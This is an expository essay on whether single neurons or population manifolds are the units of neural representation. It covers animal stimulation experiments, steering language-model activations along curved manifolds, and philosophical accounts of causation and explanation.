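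The researchers held each mouse's head still under a microscope while it watched other mice fight, and fitted a dynamical model to its neural activity. They then used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons fire in response to light, to stimulate groups of about five cells. Some groups were made up of cells that contributed strongly to the slow dimension, and others of cells that contributed to a different, fast dimension. The researchers measured how the population's activity changed after each pulse of light.

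Light pulses to the first kind of group pushed activity along the line, where it stayed after the light went off, and later pulses added to it. Pulses to the second kind pushed activity off the line, and it soon fell back. This second kind served as the baseline, showing that not every burst of stimulation leaves lasting activity in this area. If the line were only an artifact of the fitting method, it would not have predicted which pulses had lasting effects. This is among the best evidence that a manifold can reflect a circuit's own dynamics.

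This result is weaker evidence against single neurons as units. The researchers chose different cells for on-line and off-line stimulation, based on how much each cell contributed to a dimension. Someone who thinks neurons are the units could say that the cells in one set excite one another for a long time and those in the other set do not. The same study found stronger functional connections among the cells that contributed to the attractor, which fits both that explanation and one based on the attractor. The study also measured the effect on neural activity rather than on aggression, because a mouse with its head fixed cannot attack.

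### When one neuron changes behaviour

In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht showed that an animal's behaviour can depend on a single cortical cell. They trained rats to respond when a weak electric current stimulated the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They then placed a fine glass pipette beside one neuron and made only that neuron fire a short train of spikes. The rats responded more often on these trials than on trials without stimulation. On average, stimulation produced a response on about 5% of trials. The effect varied widely from cell to cell. It was weak for cells that appeared excitatory, and stronger but less consistent for cells that appeared inhibitory.

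An effect of 5% is large for one neuron among the many thousands in that part of the cortex. It rules out the strongest version of the population view, that a single cell is too small a part of the whole to matter. But the rats had only learned to report that something had happened, and they gave the same response whichever cell the experimenters stimulated. The experiment therefore shows that the rest of the brain is sensitive to individual cells, but not that each cell has its own meaning, which Barlow's fourth dogma requires.

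Stimulating one neuron also moves the population's state along one axis of the state space, and probably off the manifold, because the cells that normally vary with that neuron are not stimulated. In the hypothalamus, activity pushed off the line died away quickly. The rat experiments show that even a brief disturbance can affect behaviour if a later stage has learned to detect it.

### The fly's heading circuit

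In one fruit fly circuit, researchers know the tuning, the wiring and the manifold. About 50 neurons represent the fly's heading direction. Their branches form a ring in the centre of the brain, each filling one wedge, and neighbouring wedges represent neighbouring directions. A single bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, so an experimenter can see the manifold by looking at the tissue.

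In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Vivek Jayaraman and colleagues used light to create an artificial bump of activity away from the natural one, while watching under a microscope. The natural bump disappeared. The artificial one remained after the light went off, then moved as the fly turned, much as a natural bump does. Ring attractor theory predicts all of these results.

Wiring diagrams from electron microscopy, published in 2020 and 2021, contain the connections that the theory needs to make the bump turn. They also show that inhibition between the heading cells is strongest between opposite directions, whereas the simplest model assumes it is uniform around the ring. In 2019 Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues linked the circuit to behaviour by rotating the bump artificially. Flies that had been keeping a steady course turned in the direction that would bring the bump back.

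The three descriptions agree because each cell has one preferred direction and the connections follow the order of those preferences. Exciting the cells in one wedge is therefore the same operation as moving the population to one point on the manifold, so experiments on this circuit cannot show which description identifies the real unit. The descriptions differ only in circuits where the cells have mixed tuning or a single cell's connections look random, and most of the cortex seems closer to that case.

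### Steering a language model along a curve

Researchers can set any activation in a language model to an exact value and then let the model continue running. Changing activations to alter the output is called steering. The usual method adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. If the activations that represent a concept lie on a curve, a straight line between two points on the curve leaves it between those points.

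Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions such as "What is four months after January?", along with similar ones about weekdays, letters and ages. For each correct answer, they averaged the activations in layer 28 of the model's 32 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the output probabilities, measuring the difference between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* by the Hellinger distance,

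*d*(*p*, *q*) = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖ / √2,

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For weekdays, the outputs formed a loop as the activations did. When the model answers "Monday", it gives more of the remaining probability to Sunday and Tuesday than to Thursday.

Before intervening, the researchers compared distances along the output curve with two kinds of distance between activations. The table gives the correlations.

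| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look. If neighbouring values are about evenly spaced along each curve, distance along either curve is roughly proportional to the number of steps between values, so the correlation will be close to 1 however the curves bend.

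The interventions provide better evidence. For every pair of values, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path from one average to the other, and recorded the output probabilities over 16 prompts. The curved path followed the fitted curve. The baseline was a straight line between the same end points:

**h**(*t*) = (1 − *t*)**h**₀ + *t***h**₁, with *t* running from 0 to 1.

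Probability moved steadily from each value to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between values that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the line, an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any value of the concept. A straight line can stray far from the curve. If the days of the week formed a perfect circle, Tuesday and Friday would be three-sevenths of a turn apart, and the midpoint of the line between them would be only 22% as far from the centre as the days are.

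The researchers scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the output curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) calls this score naturalness energy and writes it as the integral of that distance over the path. The curved paths stayed much closer to natural outputs.

But the curve was built from more information than the straight line. It passed through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, while the straight line used only the averages for Tuesday and Friday. Inserting a typical Wednesday activation should produce "Wednesday" even if the seven days were unrelated points. A fairer baseline would be a chain of short straight lines from each day to the next. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoints of those lines would still be 90% as far from the centre as the days. If such a chain worked as well as the smooth curve, the benefit would come from staying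 close to activations the model normally produces, and the curve itself would add little. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* removes part of the curve's advantage by learning the activation manifold without labels, though it still evaluates the results against an output curve built from labelled averages.

A reverse test avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues ignored the activation curve and searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The path they found bent much like the activation curve. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that nothing guaranteed this match, since a path through activation space could have produced messy, unrelated changes in the output. However, layer 28 is close to the end of the model, so the result shows more about how the model represents an answer it is about to give than about how it calculates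 which day comes four days after Monday.

### Steering an estimate of a number

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task that, unlike those involving weekdays, has an exact standard for a halfway answer. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the researchers changed the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the average activations traced a curve.

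The researchers then tried to steer activations for a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 without changing the spread. The baseline again used a straight line, adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. This reached a mean of 500 but made the predictions far too spread out. Steering along a curve fitted through the average activations for intermediate means kept the predictions much closer to the intended distribution.

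The straight line would have worked perfectly if the model's scores for each number had followed exact normal curves and depended linearly on the activations. Averaging the scores for 300 and 700 would then have given a normal curve centred on 500, with the same standard deviation of 100. The extra spread therefore reflects how this model represents its estimate.

The curved path is natural only in some situations. Sarfati and colleagues also gave the model lists in which the mean switched suddenly from 300 to 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became much broader and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model therefore left the curve of constant spread as it moved between estimates, so following the curve may not be the right way to imitate such a change.

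The advantage of a curved path also depends on how strongly the manifold bends. *Curveball Steering*, a study from March 2026, tested this on artificial surfaces with curvature set between 0.1 and 20. Straight-line steering deteriorated sharply above a curvature of about 8, while the nonlinear method remained stable, and the gap widened with stronger steering. The two methods are nearly the same when the concept is gently curved and the change is small.

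### A hundred neurons that control a verb

Arora and colleagues intervened on individual neurons. They studied sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet…", which should continue with "are" although the nearest noun is singular. They estimated how much each MLP neuron affected the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one, then changed the activations of the highest-ranked neurons. Changing about 100 of the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons was enough to control the preference. This neuron circuit was about as compact as a baseline circuit made from sparse autoencoder directions.

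They also tested questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Small groups of neurons represented individual steps, including the step from Dallas to Texas, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer. This result adds causal evidence to the 2026 audits that describe what neurons respond to.

Still, 100 neurons are a small population, not a single unit. Each adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so together they can also act as a direction. Each method also succeeded on a kind of concept that suits it. Verb agreement suits neurons because it has only two values, so there is no range of values for a curve to represent. The steering experiments used concepts with many ordered values, for which a curve is most useful.

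### An experiment that could choose between the levels

Interventions on both neurons and manifolds were bound to succeed sometimes. A population's state is a list of its neurons' activities, so changing the state always involves changing neurons, and vice versa. If a cause is something that makes a difference when an experimenter changes it, neurons and manifolds can both be causes. Choosing between them requires an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed.

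In the hypothalamus, for example, researchers could choose two non-overlapping groups of cells and stimulate each just enough to move the population's activity the same distance along the line attractor. If only the position on the line matters, the later activity and the animal's behaviour should be the same for both groups. If the effects differ, the identity of the cells matters beyond their contribution to the position. Researchers could also use cells with similar tuning to push the population's activity in different directions.

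Noise in the brain makes it difficult to bring neural activity to the same position twice, but feedback could help. Fehrman and Meliza simulated a network of spiking neurons that classified handwritten digits. A controller that could observe only some of the neurons continually adjusted the input images to push the network's activity along chosen paths in a low-dimensional space. It was most accurate when it used a model to predict the network's next states instead of only correcting past errors.

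Later layers of a transformer receive only the residual stream. If two different sets of neurons in one layer add the same total vector for a token, everything after that layer is identical, so it no longer matters which neurons wrote the vector. How later neurons read the vector is still an open question. To test this, researchers could steer the model from Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve but let the change reach only 100 chosen neurons in the later layers, while every other component receives the original activation. They could then do the reverse and let the change reach everything except those 100 neurons.

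If the chosen neurons account for most of the shift, a short list of neurons explains how the model uses the concept. If the shift needs small changes in thousands of neurons, the position on the curve is the shorter explanation. Random groups of 100 neurons would be a suitable baseline for the first result, and a chain of short straight lines for the second. The test would also have to measure unwanted changes in the output, because these distinguished the straight path from the curved one in both steering studies.

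## Philosophical arguments over which level is real

Experimenters have changed the behaviour of animals and networks both by altering single neurons and by pushing the activity of whole populations along manifolds. These results leave open whether an explanation of behaviour should refer to neurons or manifolds, and whether a position on a manifold is a cause or only a summary of what the neurons are doing. These are separate questions, since someone can accept that manifolds are causes and still prefer to explain behaviour with neurons, or think that manifolds explain behaviour without causing it.

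### Circuits or spaces

In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer named two ways of explaining cognition. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied the circuits behind reflexes, explains an ability by specific neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after the network theorist John Hopfield, explains it by representations, understood as regions of a neural population's state space, and by movement through that space.

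The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views both allow that neurons and populations matter, but they disagree about what comes first in an explanation. When a ball breaks a window, its speed comes first in explaining the break, and the throw then explains the speed. Similarly, for a Hopfieldian, the state of the population explains the behaviour, and the wiring explains the state. A Sherringtonian puts the wiring first, but can accept a population code as long as each cell has its own role in it. The Hopfieldian view is close to Humphries's strong principle, that reducing dimensions reveals how circuits compute.

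Barack and Krakauer compare the two views using a task in which a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. In the Sherringtonian account, cells in one visual area respond to the motion, cells in the parietal cortex add up those signals over time, and the monkey chooses when the total reaches a threshold. Many parietal cells do not add up evidence when recorded individually, but their combined activity does, so a Hopfieldian explains the choice by that activity.

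Their main argument for the Hopfieldian view is that relying on dedicated circuits would not scale. A single neuron could detect that exactly one of two inputs is active if the inputs had weights of 1 and −1 and the neuron fired whenever the absolute value of their weighted sum exceeded 0.5. But a brain built this way would need a dedicated circuit for every such combination. Similarly, people wave both to call for help and to say hello, and if each meaning needed its own cells, every reason for waving would need a separate circuit.

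This is a good argument against specialized cells but a weaker one against circuits, because the same cells and connections can take part in many patterns. Barack and Krakauer also point out that a researcher can describe any circuit as moving through a state space, whereas some systems may have no useful description in terms of cells with fixed roles. But every set of neurons has a state space, so having one is no evidence that a system computes with it.

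Grid cells are awkward for the Hopfieldian view because each is so clearly tuned. Barack and Krakauer reply that the tuning is a by-product of the space the population has learned. But many sets of tuning curves give a manifold of the same shape, so the shape alone cannot explain the cells' particular tuning. Barack and Krakauer also suggest that circuits explain older structures such as the spinal cord, while spaces explain areas that take on many different tasks.

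### Manifolds as real things

Juan Gallego, whose group compared population activity across tasks, years and animals, makes a stronger claim. In an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 234 Juan Gallego* (2026), he calls manifolds "as real as chairs and tables" and says they have causal power over the animal.

Those who consider neural manifolds real argue that a manifold reflects constraints on what a population of neurons can do, and that these constraints persist when the recorded cells change or the animal falls asleep. Persistence is a reasonable test of reality, but it does not identify the source of the constraints. Networks that share no wiring can develop similar activity when trained on the same task, so in some cases the constraints may come from the task.

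As evidence of causal power, Gallego cites an experiment from Joseph Paton's laboratory. Rats kept their noses in a port while they heard two tones, then reported whether the interval between the tones was shorter or longer than 1.5 seconds. During the interval, activity in the striatum always followed a path of the same shape, and its speed along the path was related to the rat's judgement of time. When the researchers cooled the striatum, the activity slowed and the rats reported that less time had passed. Warming it shifted both speed and judgement in the opposite direction.

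The interviewer objected that cooling might simply slow all the neurons. Gallego replied that a manifold can be reduced to its neurons, but that nobody could predict it without observing them together. That reply concerns what researchers can know, and does not show that the manifold does anything the neurons do not. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that one number, the speed along the path, was enough to predict how the rats' judgements would shift, even though cooling affected many cells.

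It is also unclear which manifolds to count. Recordings from two brain areas give two manifolds, and pooling the cells gives a third. The extent of a manifold depends on which neurons the researcher includes, whereas a table has fairly definite edges. Gallego regards this as a limitation and doubts that researchers will find an understandable mapping from neural activity to everything that people do.

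In the essay for The Transmitter, Matthew Perich, who has worked with Gallego on many of these studies, calls the choice between neurons and manifolds a false dichotomy. Perich notes that a few specific neurons can be essential for recalling a memory. But nearly all of a neuron's inputs come from other neurons, so its activity is best understood in relation to theirs. Research on cell types fits this position. According to *Liset de la Prida explains how neuron subtypes may control the activity* (Middlebrooks, 2026), de la Prida found that specific types of neuron control how manifolds form and function. A Hopfieldian could also accept this finding as an explanation of the manifold. Perich's position does more to settle what exists than which level should come first in an explanation.

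### Explaining and describing

A model can predict behaviour accurately without explaining it. When people wag their index fingers in alternation and speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to a mirror-image movement. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz equation predicts this switch from the phase difference between the fingers. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that the equation only redescribes the movement, because the phase difference does not correspond to anything in the nervous system that produces it.

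Kaplan and Craver are mechanists, who hold that explaining something means showing how the parts of a system produce it. They require a model's variables to correspond to parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and its equations to correspond to causal relations among these. The fly's heading ring meets this requirement easily, because each position on the manifold corresponds to a place in the tissue. A direction in prefrontal cortex activity is harder to judge, because no separate group of cells corresponds to it. It meets the requirement only if a pattern of weights across all the cells counts as an organizational feature.

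According to Ross in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Kaplan and Craver also hold that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. Ross's counterexample concerns neurons that have different ion channels but all begin firing in the same way, at very low rates that rise smoothly with the input. A simple mathematical model explains why they behave alike by leaving out the details in which they differ. Adding each cell's channels would help explain that cell but would obscure what the cells have in common. A defender of manifolds can make the same argument about neural populations in different animals.

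Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2018 that some explanations in neuroscience are not causal. In an efficient coding explanation, a mathematical principle shows why a certain response would carry information with few resources. Researchers can infer how the neurons would differ if the principle were different, although nobody can intervene on mathematics. The limit Stringer and colleagues derived for smooth codes may be an example, since it explains why the visual cortex does not spread its variance over even more dimensions. But the limit depends on how many ways the images vary, which an experimenter can change, so the explanation is partly causal. If Chirimuuta is right, a manifold could explain behaviour even if only cells caused it.

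### The exclusion argument

The argument that cells do all the causing has a standard form, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed for thoughts and brain states. Applied to manifolds, it has four steps:

1. The neurons' states fix the population's state. If every firing rate is the same, the position on the manifold is the same.
2. The neurons' activity is enough to produce the behaviour.
3. If one thing is enough to produce an effect, nothing else causes it as well, except in unusual cases such as two people shooting the same target at once.
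4. The position on the manifold therefore adds nothing to what the neurons do.

The first two steps are hard to deny, but the argument also applies to neurons. A cell's molecules determine its firing rate, and their activity is enough to produce everything the cell does, so by the same steps the firing rate adds nothing either. Likewise, the electrical states of the chip determine every activation in an artificial network. Anyone who uses the argument against manifolds needs a separate reason not to apply it to neurons.

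The interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward set out in 2003, rejects the third step. It holds that X causes Y if changing X while leaving other variables alone would change Y in at least some circumstances. An experimenter cannot move a population along its manifold without changing any neuron's rate, but only because the rates make up the population's position. In the same way, a team's total score cannot rise unless a player's score changes. The requirement to leave other variables alone therefore applies only to variables that could have stayed the same. On this reading, the neurons and the manifold do not compete as causes in the way that two shooters do.

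Even if both levels contain causes, researchers still have to choose between them. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) defends proportionality and stability as tests for choosing. A cause is proportional to its effect if it includes the details that make a difference and leaves out those that don't. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, the square being red is a more proportional cause of a peck than the square being scarlet. A causal relation is stable if it continues to hold when other circumstances change.

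Andreas Pommer applies both tests to manifolds in *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, an abstract in the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *ESPP 2026 Book of Abstracts*. Pommer argues that causal explanations of cognition should cite population variables because they are stable across animals and behavioural states, they stay the same when the recorded cells change, and experimenters can intervene on them independently.

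The studies that compared different days and animals found similar activity, but they did not intervene to test whether that activity had the same effects. As evidence from interventions, Pommer cites Sadtler and colleagues, who changed the decoder rather than the brain, and Vinograd and colleagues, who pushed neural activity along a line attractor. Pommer also claims that only the population level contains the information needed to say how behaviour would change. This is true in comparison with tuning curves studied one at a time, but it is not literally true, because a complete list of firing rates determines the population's state.

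### A test with two neurons

Suppose two neurons fire at rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, and a muscle's response is *r*₁ + *r*₂. The states (3, 1) and (1, 3) both produce a response of 4. Raising the sum to 6 raises the response to 6, whichever neuron supplies the extra spikes. Each neuron is a cause, since changing either rate alone changes the response. But the sum is the more proportional cause, because once it is fixed, how the firing is divided between the neurons makes no difference to the response.

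Now suppose the muscle's response is *r*₁ + 0.5*r*₂. The same two states, both with a sum of 4, produce responses of 3.5 and 2.5. Raising the sum to 6 has no definite effect, because the response could be anything from 3, if all the spikes come from the second neuron, to 6, if they all come from the first. It could even fall, from 4 in the state (4, 0) to 3 in the state (0, 6). Total cholesterol is a well-known medical example. It combines two kinds of cholesterol with different relations to heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind rises.

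The weighted sum *r*₁ + 0.5*r*₂ is also a population variable, and it determines the second muscle's response exactly, so the failure does not count against population variables in general. The two sums correspond to different directions in the state space. The right direction depends on how the next stage weights the neurons, which cannot be determined from their activity alone.

The mistake can go unnoticed when neural activity stays on a manifold. If the two neurons always fire at equal rates, their states lie on a line, and the second muscle's response is always 0.75 times the plain sum. PCA would identify the plain sum as the main direction, and the sum would predict the response perfectly in every recording. The prediction would fail only when an experimenter made one neuron fire without the other. In Woodward's terms, the relation is stable only along the manifold.

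A population variable can also lose its advantage when there is more than one readout. If both muscles matter, an explanation needs both sums, and two different sums of two rates determine both rates, so the population description is no shorter than the list of neurons. But with 1,000 neurons and five independent linear readouts, five numbers are enough.

The example suggests a condition that a manifold coordinate *m* must meet to be a proper cause of a behaviour *B*. Let *B*(**r**) be the average behaviour that follows when an experimenter sets the firing rates to **r**. Changing *m* must change the behaviour, and for any two states in the range that the explanation covers,

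if *m*(**r**) = *m*(**r**′), then *B*(**r**) = *B*(**r**′).

*Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward, describes the same relation between levels in general terms. Lower-level details matter by themselves, but some become irrelevant once the higher-level facts are given. This independence can be partial, so a manifold coordinate might make most differences between neurons irrelevant while a few still matter.

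The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* argues that brains often work this way. Downstream neurons can respond the same way to patterns that differ in detail, so the details are often incidental. The condition makes this claim testable circuit by circuit, and the proposed comparison of two separate groups of hypothalamic cells would be one such test.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases its account of computation on causal abstraction, which has a similar requirement for artificial networks. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and a rule that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Changing the activations and then translating them must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm. If the algorithm's variable is the plain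 sum, the first two-neuron circuit meets this requirement and the second does not.

On its own, the condition is too easy to meet. The full list of firing rates always meets it, because different states have different lists. So does a variable defined as "whatever state produces this response". Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, raises this kind of objection to interventionism as a whole, arguing that its tests select explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are nearly empty.

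Woodward answers the first half of the objection by saying that a complete physical description is never available in practice. That is true of brains, but researchers can read every activation in an artificial network, so preferring the manifold there needs another justification, such as a much shorter explanation that loses little accuracy. To avoid the second half, a manifold coordinate must be defined without mentioning its effect. The head-direction ring meets this condition because Chaudhuri and colleagues found it without using the animal's behaviour.

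### What carries content

A coordinate can meet the causal condition without representing anything. Philosophers call the physical thing that carries a meaning its vehicle, as ink is the vehicle of a printed word. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston argues against the common assumption that each content has its own vehicle in a separate part of the brain, and that the causal steps between these parts match the steps of an algorithm. Burnston calls this assumption algorithmic homuncularism and takes Nicholas Shea's 2018 account as its clearest statement.

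One of Burnston's cases is the choice between two rewards. In a step-by-step model, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex represent the value of each option, and others then compute the value of the chosen one. Laurence Hunt and colleagues found cells whose firing followed the chosen value. But activity across the population also rose faster when the values were high, and when they controlled for that speed, the correlation with chosen value disappeared. The signal that looked like a separate step was a by-product of how quickly the whole population moved towards a decision. The cells' correlations with the values of particular objects remained after the same analysis, so the result removes only one step from the model.

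Erin Rich and Joni Wallis found further evidence against a single comparison step. While a monkey chose between two pictures, the neural population alternated between states representing one picture's value and states representing the other's. It alternated more often when the values were close, and the monkey took longer to choose on those trials.

Burnston's second case, which Pommer also uses, is a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Monkeys saw dots that varied in colour and direction of movement, and a cue indicated which to judge. Most of the recorded prefrontal cells responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice. When colour was irrelevant, it still changed the population's state but did not push it consistently towards either choice.

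Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on the task and found two line attractors, one for each cue. A brief pulse of relevant information moved the network's state along the line, where it stayed, but after a pulse of irrelevant information the state returned to where it had been. They intervened on the model, so the results show how a prefrontal circuit could do the task, not that the monkeys' circuits do it this way.

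Shea describes this system as having one vehicle for motion and colour and another for the cue. Burnston argues that no fact about the cells settles whether there are two vehicles, one or three. Part of this argument relies too heavily on how the researchers calculated each direction. They used the whole population, which they could have done even if motion and colour had separate cells. The cells' mixed responses support the argument better, and the survey by Posani and colleagues suggests that such mixing is normal outside the early sensory areas.

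Burnston concludes that vehicles exist but need not be separate parts. Motion and colour have distinct vehicles if variation in each has a distinct effect on the population's dynamics and those effects enable the animal to do the task. Two directions in the population's activity can therefore be two vehicles even if the same cells carry both. Burnston calls this a limited realism, because it covers contents closely tied to the task and the environment and may not extend to thoughts that a sentence could express.

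Others doubt that neural states need to be called representations. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey argue that describing a neural state as a "causal mediator", a link between input and behaviour, can explain and predict just as much as calling it a representation. They want stronger evidence before using that term, including evidence of how later computations use the state. This sets a higher standard for the neural populations that Krakauer had earlier used to explain cognition.

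Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* defends representational explanations without defining representation. Historians understand a pin and slot in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device, by treating their motion as the uneven motion of the Moon. The astronomy can model how the gears affect one another whether or not the gears represent the Moon in some deeper sense. In the same way, we are justified in calling the head-direction ring a representation of angles if the geometry of angles is a good model of the circuit's causes and effects.

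### What the positions imply for neurons, directions and feature manifolds

The positions give different answers when applied to the three candidate units in an artificial network.

| Position | Neuron | Direction | Feature manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherringtonian | Explains behaviour, together with its connections | Summarizes what several neurons do | Needs explaining by the circuit |
| Hopfieldian | Helps to explain the space | Explains behaviour as an axis of the space | Explains behaviour as a region of the space |
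| Manifold realism | Real, but a poor guide to the whole | Real if it persists and has effects | Real if it persists and has effects |
| Mechanist | Counts as a part | Counts if its weights are part of the network's organization | Counts if an identified mechanism keeps activity on it |
| Interventionist | A cause if changing it changes the output | A proper cause if states equally far along it have the same effect | A proper cause if states at the same position have the same effect |
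| Burnston | Seldom the vehicle of one content where responses are mixed | A vehicle if its variable has a distinct effect that serves the task | A vehicle on the same terms |

In Perich's view, neurons, directions and manifolds can all be real at once, and in Chirimuuta's, a direction or a manifold can explain something without causing it.

Different criteria for calling a manifold real can give different results for the circle that the months form in a language model. Word statistics produce this circle in many models, so it persists, which is Gallego's first reason for calling a manifold real. But the circle could persist without the model using it, and if later layers ignored it, it would fail the interventionist condition. A mechanist would also ask what in the network produces the circle, which the co-occurrence theory explains for word embeddings but not for the later layers of a transformer.

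In a transformer, the full residual stream across all tokens meets the interventionist condition exactly, because later layers receive no other input. A single direction in the stream is a much shorter description, but it meets the condition only if the remaining coordinates don't affect the output in question.

The answer can therefore change with the effect a researcher wants to explain. In Sarfati and colleagues' steering experiment, for example, the straight and curved paths led to about the same predicted mean but different spreads. A coordinate that recorded only the predicted mean could be a proper cause of the model's best guess, but not of its confidence in that guess.

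## Which arguments carry over from brains to artificial networks

Interpretability researchers, like neuroscientists before them, began with single units, found many of them messy and turned to populations. The history of neuroscience is hard to use as a guide to what comes next, because it is unclear which stage of it interpretability research has reached. A linear feature resembles both the tuned neuron and the population code that replaced it.

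### Two ways to compare a linear feature with a brain

Researchers study a linear feature much as physiologists study a cell. They measure how active it is on many inputs, look at the inputs that activate it most and give it a label. But the feature is also a pattern across many neurons, most of which also take part in other patterns. In that respect it is like a coding dimension, such as a line in the state space where the position along it shows where an animal is attending.

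If a feature is like a cell, neuroscientists' move from single neurons to manifolds is a reason for caution about sparse autoencoders. A researcher who labels directions one at a time can miss a shape that only a group of them traces, as Bhalla and colleagues found for temperature. If a feature is like a coding dimension, interpretability researchers already moved to populations when they began studying directions instead of neurons. The more important concerns are then that a signal an observer can read may affect nothing, and that a direction found with one set of inputs may not hold for another. The return to neurons in 2026 swaps one list of single units for another under the first comparison, but undoes the move to populations under the second.

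Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish a feature's representation vector, which is added to the activations when the feature is present, from its probe vector, the set of weights used to read the feature back. Suppose that in a layer of two neurons a "cat" feature adds (1, 0) and a "happy" feature adds (0.6, 0.8). When both are present, the activation is (1.6, 0.8), and reading along the cat direction gives 1.6 instead of 1. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 because it is perpendicular to the happy direction.

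The probe vector gives a feature its tuning curve, as input weights do for a neuron. The representation vector is a population pattern, like the line from one average brain state to another. A sparse autoencoder also learns two vectors for each feature, one for reading and one for writing, so "the direction of the feature" can mean either. A person needs the probe vector to detect a concept and the representation vector to add it to a model's activations.

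### How brains and language models differ

Most arguments about units of representation depend on facts about how researchers record a system and how it works. The main differences are these.

| | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Units recorded | A small sample | All of them |
| Same input twice | Different responses | The same activations |
| Change over time | The same connections act at every moment | Each layer has its own weights, and attention reads earlier tokens |
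| Privileged axes | Neurons | MLP neurons, but in theory no axes of the residual stream |
| Typical input | One laboratory task | Any text, with many features active at once |

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, which removes one reason for describing populations instead of single cells. Neuroscientists align activity from different days partly because their electrodes lose cells, a problem that doesn't arise when studying a single model. Averaging a brain's responses to repeated showings of one picture removes mostly noise. A model's activations repeat exactly for the same prompt, so averaging them over many different prompts about March instead removes real information about everything else in those prompts.

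Repeatability also makes a code less dependent on individual neurons. An ordinary language model has no noise in its neurons and needs no extra resources to run a strongly active one, and the output of a gated neuron has no fixed limits. Of the four properties that make the neuron axes of a brain matter, only the nonlinearity remains, and it is not applied to the residual stream.

Training can also make a network's original axes, its individual neurons and residual stream coordinates, special. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models with most weights set to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the resulting circuits, neurons and single coordinates of the residual stream often matched natural concepts. Limiting connections favors the original axes because rotating them would generally turn a weight matrix of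 mostly zeros into one with few zeros. Brains also have limited wiring, so in this respect these models resemble brains more than ordinary transformers do.

The range of inputs matters because linear readouts need many more neurons when many features are active together. Garg and colleagues calculated how many neurons a layer needs for a readout to recover any *k* active features out of *m*. With a suitable nonlinear decoder, a number proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. Linear readouts need at least about *k*² log(*m*/*k*) / log *k*, so doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples the neurons required. These figures are for the worst combinations of features, and typical ones may need fewer neurons. Still, linear methods that work well on recordings from a monkey reaching for eight targets are harder to apply to a network processing ordinary text.

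### Messy tuning as an argument against single units

Neuroscientists found prefrontal cells that mixed several variables, and many concluded that the population was the proper unit. Bricken and colleagues made a similar argument about artificial neurons in 2023. The argument works only if the mixing is a property of the units themselves and not a product of the observer's labels or tools. Later work has weakened that premise for language models, because Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues found far fewer unrelated functions per neuron with better tools.

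Clean tuning in single units also doesn't show that they are the units of representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites image networks in which a unit's selectivity was sometimes a poor guide to how much performance depended on that unit.

A single neuron can also be easy to interpret and still be too small a unit of representation. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction. They linked neurons that repeatedly appeared together, used these links to divide the neurons into groups, and tested the groups on new prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

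Switching off those six neurons changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average. When the researchers instead kept the six, along with four neurons that influence a large share of all prompts, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 in those layers, the probability changed by only 0.08. Yet removing any one of the six did almost nothing, because they are redundant. This redundancy, not the neurons' tuning, is why the single neuron fails as a unit here.

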